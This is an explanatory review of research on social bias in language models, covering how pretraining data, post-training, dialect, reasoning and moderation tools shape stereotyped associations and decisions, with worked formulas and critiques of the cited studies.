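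Because nothing else changed, the experiment is strong evidence that pronouns in pretraining text affect gender bias. It also shows that later training can change stereotypes learned early. If 70% of the gendered pronouns in a corpus were masculine, replacing the masculine ones with feminine ones in the last 7% of training would lower the masculine share over the whole run only to about 65%. The effect on the largest model seems too large to be explained by such a small shift, so text seen late in training probably has more influence than its share of the total.

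What the model learned is less certain. The altered text contained no masculine pronouns, so a model might have become more likely to use "her" for anyone. If half of the stereotyped answers are feminine, a model that always uses "her" scores 50% and looks unbiased. This could explain a fall towards 50%, but not the largest model's fall below 50%.

### Counterfactual sentences

A more balanced method, counterfactual data augmentation, keeps each sentence and adds a copy with the gender reversed, such as "he works as a nurse" for "she works as a nurse". Trhlik and colleagues applied it to their whole corpus, which grew by 59%. The model learned more slowly at first but nearly reached its usual performance, and its bias stopped growing when it would otherwise have continued to. Adding the same number of random duplicates reduced performance equally but reduced bias only slightly. The result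 held across four random seeds, so it is more reliable than most findings in this area.

Trhlik and colleagues also tested a method from 2022, in which a language model rewrites sentences by randomly changing references to gender and race. It lowered bias more than the counterfactual copies did, and performance improved slightly. The 2022 study had reported the same pattern for RoBERTa, which took roughly 800 times as much computing time to train as Trhlik and colleagues' small models. They present these small models as a way to find promising remedies, and say developers still need to confirm the results on large ones.

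Both methods even out which words appear with which groups, but this can increase the number of abusive passages about a group. In the toy corpus, 10% of A's 1,000 mentions and 1% of B's 100,000 are abusive. If developers add a copy of every passage with the names exchanged, each group has 101,000 mentions, of which 1,100 are abusive. The rate for A falls from 10% to 1.1%, and a model trained on this corpus would treat the two groups alike. But the number of abusive mentions of A rises from 100 to 1,100. Developers who want less abuse as well as equal treatment would have to delete the abusive passages before making the copies.

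## What post-training changes and what users meet

Most of those experiments used models that had not gone through post-training. Developers use post-training partly to stop chat assistants from insulting people. It can make abusive answers very rare while changing little of what the model learned from its training data.

### How training lowers the odds of an answer

Post-training usually has several stages. Supervised fine-tuning works like pretraining, but on sample answers. In preference training, people or other models compare two answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred answer more likely. In reward training, the model writes its own answers and a program scores them, for example by checking the result of a calculation.

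In the usual mathematical description of preference and reward training, the developer wants a high average reward but also penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting point. The penalty is the divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones, multiplied by a constant $\beta$. If $p_0$ is the starting model and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the best possible new model is

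$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In the toy corpus, abuse follows 10% of mentions of group A and 1% of mentions of group B. Suppose the reward for abuse is low enough that $e^{r/\beta}$ is 1/100, while the same factor for harmless answers is 1. The probability of abuse then falls to about 0.11% for A and 0.01% for B. Users will hardly ever see abuse of either group, but abuse of A is still about 11 times as likely as abuse of B.

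If two answers receive the same reward, the formula leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. A grader will mark down a slur, but may see nothing wrong when a model suggests the secretary's job to one candidate and the manager's job to another, so the base model's associations can remain unchanged after post-training. The formula is only a rough guide, because real training does not reach the ideal solution and what a model learns from one prompt affects its answers to others.

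Reward models, which stand in for human graders in post-training, can also be biased. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research in which these models were on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American Language and often scored such texts below mainstream English ones. Post-training with a biased reward model could add further bias to any the language model learned from its corpus.

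There is good evidence that post-training changes open-ended writing. In the published version of their study, Hu and colleagues gave 77 models sentence openings such as "We are". Nearly all of the base models wrote continuations that favoured the speaker's own group and disparaged others, but only some of the post-trained models clearly did. A polite model may still have been trained on very impolite text. The 4chan-trained model, for example, was less toxic after correction than its counterpart trained on clean data.

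### Stereotype scores before and after

Yahia and colleagues followed OLMo 2 1B through all of its post-training. The table gives the model's CrowS-Pairs scores. Mid-training is a short stage between pretraining and post-training.

| Stage just completed | All pairs | Race | Gender | Nationality | Sexual orientation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 59.7% | 59.5% | 64.7% | 53.2% | 44.1% |
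| Mid-training | 59.7% | 60.0% | 62.2% | 53.2% | 48.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.1% | 56.7% | 64.7% | 56.5% | 40.9% |
| Preference training | 59.9% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 57.9% | 41.9% |
| Reward training | 59.7% | 56.3% | 65.6% | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The overall score changed by one sentence pair out of 1,677 between the end of mid-training and the final model, partly because changes in different categories cancelled out. The final model preferred the stereotype in 19 fewer of the 508 pairs about race and in 10 more of the 216 about nationality. The correlation between the model's preferences and word patterns in its corpus also changed little during post-training.

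The benchmark tests a model on ordinary sentences outside any conversation, whereas post-training mostly teaches it how to answer requests. A model could learn to avoid stereotypes in its answers and still assign the same probability to a stereotyped sentence written by someone else. The stable scores are therefore decent evidence that the learned associations remain, but weak evidence about the answers users see.

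### Swapping activations between models

Yahia and colleagues also used activation patching to look inside the models. As a model processes a sentence, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each word at each layer. The researchers first recorded the activations for a sentence such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and for its counterpart with "diligent". They then reran the sentences with random noise added to the numbers for "Italy", which hid the country from the model and weakened its stereotyped preference. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one recorded activation. If the preference returns, that activation must carry information the preference depends on.

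Let $L$ be the average difference between the log-probabilities of the stereotyped and the counter-stereotyped sentence. The share of the preference that one activation restores is

$$\frac{L_{\text{restored}} - L_{\text{noisy}}}{L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{noisy}}}.$$

If the preference is 0.24 in the first run, 0.04 with noise and 0.20 after the repair, the activation has restored 80% of what the noise removed.

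Yahia and colleagues compared small base versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 with their post-trained versions by putting activations from one into the other. They used sentences about gender, race and professions. In the first layer, at the word naming the group, an activation from the other version restored almost exactly as much of a model's preference as the model's own activation did. The two shares never differed by more than 0.024. They conclude that post-training preserves the way these models represent bias.

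That is probably right, but the test was easy to pass because post-training had barely changed the models' parameters. The median cosine similarity between corresponding sets of parameters was 0.987 for Llama, 0.995 for OLMo and 0.9999 for Qwen, where 1 means that two sets point in the same direction. Two networks this similar could exchange activations for nearly anything they had learned, including simple facts such as the capital of Italy. The largest of these models has 1.5 billion parameters, so heavier post-training of a much larger model might have a different effect.

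The strength of the preferences changed by between −9% and +14% across the nine combinations of model and type of bias. Only the increases for gender and professions in OLMo and for professions in Qwen were clearly different from zero.

Yahia and colleagues infer that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. But their results show only that ordinary post-training left stereotypes in place, and a post-training method aimed specifically at stereotypes might do better.

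### Judging people by their dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence of a gap between what post-trained models say about a group and how they treat its members. The researchers gave 12 models, now mostly obsolete, short texts in African American English or Standard American English and asked what the writers were like. One text begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its counterpart begins "I am so happy when I wake up". The prompts never mentioned race.

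Hofmann and colleagues called the resulting associations covert and compared them with the overt associations that appeared when they asked about African Americans by name. People had rated how favourable each adjective was on a scale from −2 to 2, and the table gives the average rating of the adjectives most strongly associated with the group.

| Association | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
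| --- | --- | --- |
| Overt (the prompt names African Americans) | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert (the text is in African American English) | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt associations became much more favourable from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, while the covert ones hardly changed. Hofmann and colleagues write that models trained with human feedback have stronger covert prejudice, but the difference between these two models was not significant. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of human feedback, because the models may have differed in other ways.

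The dialect also affected the models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where a text by the defendant was the only evidence, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with Standard American English. No court works like this, but an employer might well use a language model to screen applicants' social-media posts.

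Hofmann and colleagues did not examine the training corpora, but they suspect that the models learned these associations from web text, which includes parodies of the dialect. This would fit with what Deas and colleagues found in C4, where about half of the texts with features of the dialect probably did not come from native speakers. In Lopez's terms, such parodies would be wrong depiction, and therefore socio-technical data bias, even if they contained no slurs. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and found that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not adequately explain the results.

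*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of bias in Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. The models rated tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and aggression. Tweets in African American English received worse ratings, and the gap grew when a model saw both dialect versions of a tweet at once. The larger gap matters because people often use models to compare candidates.

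Naming the dialect in the prompt widened the gap further, which Kondapally and colleagues present as contrary to Hofmann's result. But Hofmann's overt prompts named African Americans, a group that graders have surely been alert to, whereas Kondapally's named only a dialect. A grader may see a low rating for a tweet's articulation as a comment on language rather than on race.

Both studies used a collection of 2,019 tweets that crowd workers had translated into Standard American English. These paid workers probably wrote more carefully than the tweets' original authors, which may explain some of the gap in ratings for articulation or sophistication. Hofmann and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also using unrelated tweets in each dialect, and got broadly the same results.

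### Passing an explicit test

Standard tests can miss biases like these. A question in BBQ, a widely used benchmark, might describe a janitor and a scientist talking about their jobs and ask which of them had failed classes at school. The text doesn't answer this, so the model should reply that it cannot tell. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* that GPT-4 did so for 98% of such questions.

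For these questions, BBQ multiplies the share of wrong answers by a number between −1 and 1 that measures how stereotyped the model's guesses are. If 2% of answers are wrong, the score cannot exceed 0.02 even if every guess follows the stereotype. A low score is good for users who ask such questions, but it shows only that the model has learned not to guess. It can also be accidental, as Yahia and colleagues found that small OLMo models strongly favoured particular answer letters, which may have kept their BBQ scores near zero although they preferred stereotyped sentences on other tests.

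Bai and colleagues therefore adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into paired categories. The model gets a list of words and has to write one of two names or labels after each. In the test of gender and science, let $N(\text{girl}, \text{hum})$ be the number of humanities subjects that the model labels "girl", and define the other counts in the same way. The score is

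$$\frac{N(\text{girl}, \text{hum})}{N(\text{girl}, \text{hum}) + N(\text{girl}, \text{sci})} + \frac{N(\text{boy}, \text{sci})}{N(\text{boy}, \text{hum}) + N(\text{boy}, \text{sci})} - 1.$$

The score is 1 if every pairing follows the stereotype and 0 if there is no pattern. In one published answer, GPT-4 paired "girl" with five of seven humanities subjects and "boy" with five of seven sciences, for a score of 0.43. In another, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black", for a score of 1.

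The eight post-trained models showed significant bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. None refused the word test, but they refused up to a fifth of the decision tasks in the same study. A list of paired words doesn't look objectionable, so this fits the idea that post-training acts on content that does.

However, the test requires an answer for every word and offers only two labels, so the stereotype may be the only obvious rule for matching words to labels. A model that recognizes the stereotype could use it to complete the test without applying it anywhere else.

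### Black as a race and black as a colour

The strongest racial biases in Bai and colleagues' study involved the words "black" and "white", while names of African origin produced weaker ones. It is therefore important to know whether the models treated "black" as referring to people at all.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with its post-trained version. When prompts asked explicitly whether the model agreed with a link between "black" and something negative, agreement fell from 49.6% to 8.1% after post-training. But on word-association prompts, where 50% would be neutral, the share of answers linking "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

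Part of this change may come from better obedience. Base models are poor at following instructions. If the base model had the same association as the post-trained one but answered at random on two thirds of the prompts, its score would be

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 91.4\% + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 50\% \approx 64\%,$$

which is almost exactly what Sun and colleagues measured. A base model's agreement with about half of the explicit statements could be close to guesswork for the same reason.

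When the prompt made clear that it was about colours, the post-trained model scored 93.6%, about the same as before. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the two colour words, the score dropped to 38.5%, so the model linked the negative words with white people's names more often than with Black people's.

Sun and colleagues then found that the base version of the smaller Llama 3 8B represented "black" about equally as a race and as a colour, while the post-trained version represented it more as a colour. They argue that the post-trained model overlooks race when the context is ambiguous, so its safety training doesn't take effect. When they inserted activations from the phrase "Race: black and white", the share of biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

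The experiment supports their explanation but weakens the word test as a measure of racism. Many English phrases that have nothing to do with people link the colour black with death, crime and bad moods. If the model is treating the word as a colour, a score of 91.4% is weak evidence of how it would treat a Black applicant. The score was still 71.2% after the researchers pushed the model towards the racial meaning, and that result is harder to dismiss.

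### Reasoning before answering

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test with and without this reasoning on 15 of the stereotypes for which Bai and colleagues found consistent bias. The scores below are averages over the 15 stereotypes, and the last two columns show them as the percentage of words the models paired with the stereotyped label.

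| Model family | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning | Stereotyped pairings without | Stereotyped pairings with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 | 71% | 57% |
| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 | 79% | 59% |
| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 | 76% | 75% |
| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 | 73% | 73% |

The GPT row compares two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so differences in their training could explain part of the drop. For Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the researchers only switched reasoning on or off. Turning it on clearly reduced the bias in Claude but made no significant difference in Gemini. The Llama model had no such switch, so they asked it to think step by step.

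Some neutral words tend to appear near positive or negative ones, as "cause" does near "damage" or "illness". In the same comparison with such words, reasoning did not reduce these associations. Reasoning therefore seems unlikely to weaken learned word patterns in general. More plausibly, it lets some models recognize a social stereotype and apply what they learned about it in post-training. Reasoning had the largest effect on the stereotype linking Black people with guilt, and almost none on those about skin tone and body weight, where words like "dark" and "thin" have many other uses.

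Developers increasingly turn reasoning on by default, so word tests of older models may overstate the bias in some current products. The Gemini result suggests that the tests may be about right for others.

### Biases that run the other way

Several results are hard to explain if models simply inherit the prejudices of their corpora. In Bai and colleagues' study, models associated gay people with positive words and favoured gay candidates in decisions, even though "gay" often appears in abusive posts. Llama 3 70B linked negative words with white people's names. The Instruct version of OLMo 7B wrote about women more often than men in most occupations, although men heavily outnumbered women in its corpus.

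The formula for post-training allows for such reversals. Suppose that graders are stricter about abuse of group A, so that its factor is 1/10,000 while the factor for B remains 1/100. Abuse then has a probability of about 0.001% for A and 0.01% for B. The model produces abuse of B about nine times as often as abuse of A, even though it learned the opposite pattern from its corpus. These studies don't show whether graders really treat groups this differently, because none of them looked at the preference data behind the models they tested.

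The direction of bias can also differ between groups in a single model. GPT-4 tended to recommend candidates with Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arabic names for lower-status jobs and those with white names for higher-status ones. In this test, GPT-4 generated short profiles of two candidates, then recommended which should apply to be a secretary and which an executive. Choosing among 50 real applicants for one vacancy is a different decision, so this test cannot show which applicants a model would reject.

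A model's answers can also depend on how users describe themselves and which dialect they write in. Haq and Saldías had two post-trained open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, complete statements from Wikipedia. When the user introduced himself as a Black man, the models refused more often and their answers moved further from the original text. When the instruction was in African American English or Singaporean English instead, refusals fell almost to zero and the answers were slightly closer to the original but more negative, especially about politics and religion.

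Hofmann and colleagues measured how models judge writers, not how they serve them, so this does not contradict their findings. The evidence is also thin, because each dialect appeared in only one artificial instruction. The African American English instruction began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", and different wording might have had a different effect.

Some biases may not come from the training text. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models can form new ones while making decisions. In a hypothetical case, a model that assigns jobs might try a worker from one town, get good results, and keep choosing people from that town without trying workers from elsewhere. It would then discriminate between towns even though its training text contained no stereotypes about them.

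### When a moderation tool inherits the association

Developers often build hate-speech detectors by fine-tuning a pretrained language model on posts that people have labelled. According to Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, bias can enter such a detector through the labellers' own stereotypes and through the language model, which may already place words about disabled people, for example, close to negative words. In the researchers' tests, a detector's mistakes about a group were related to the stereotypes of that group in ordinary language.

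The association affects people who never use a chatbot, because a detector that treats "gay" as a warning sign can remove a harmless post by a gay user. These mistakes can also shape later corpora, since a crawler can't copy a deleted post.

The SOS score did not reliably predict a detector's accuracy, which agrees with earlier research led by Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant. But in *Systematic Offensive Stereotyping (SOS) Bias in Language Models*, Elsafoury also found signs that the score affects a detector's fairness. Both findings can hold because errors affecting a small group barely change the average. If 1% of harmless posts mention the group and the detector wrongly flags a fifth of those, its overall error rate for harmless posts rises by at most 0.2 percentage points, though the group's members would notice the problem. Still, three models are too few to establish that the score predicts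 unfairness in general.

### Do bias scores predict decisions?

Different bias measures do not rank models in the same order. In Elsafoury's comparison of three models, RoBERTa had the highest scores for religious bias on CrowS-Pairs (0.771) and StereoSet (0.642) but the lowest on SEAT (0.126), a test that compares the internal representations of sentences. These measures cannot all be good predictors of the same harm.

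In an earlier version of their paper, titled *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported that the word test predicted biased decisions better than measures based on word embeddings did. This is encouraging, but the researchers had designed each decision task to match a word test. If a model links Ben with management and Julia with weddings, it is not very surprising that it also picks Ben to lead the management workshop and Julia to lead the wedding one.

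Even so, the word-association and decision tests sometimes disagreed. Asian and Hispanic names produced no bias in the word test, yet GPT-4 steered candidates with such names towards lower-status jobs. For body weight, the word test found bias, but there was no significant bias in the decisions. Larger models showed more word-association bias, but decision bias was unrelated to model size. A company therefore could not safely choose between two models by their word-association scores alone.

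In a newer experiment, Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings, using the model's own ratings of the Standard American English version as the target. This narrowed the gap for several traits, including intelligence and politeness, when the model rated one tweet at a time. When it rated the two versions side by side, the improvement was not consistent across traits. An employer who had tested the fine-tuned model on single applications could therefore still get biased results when using it to rank a shortlist.
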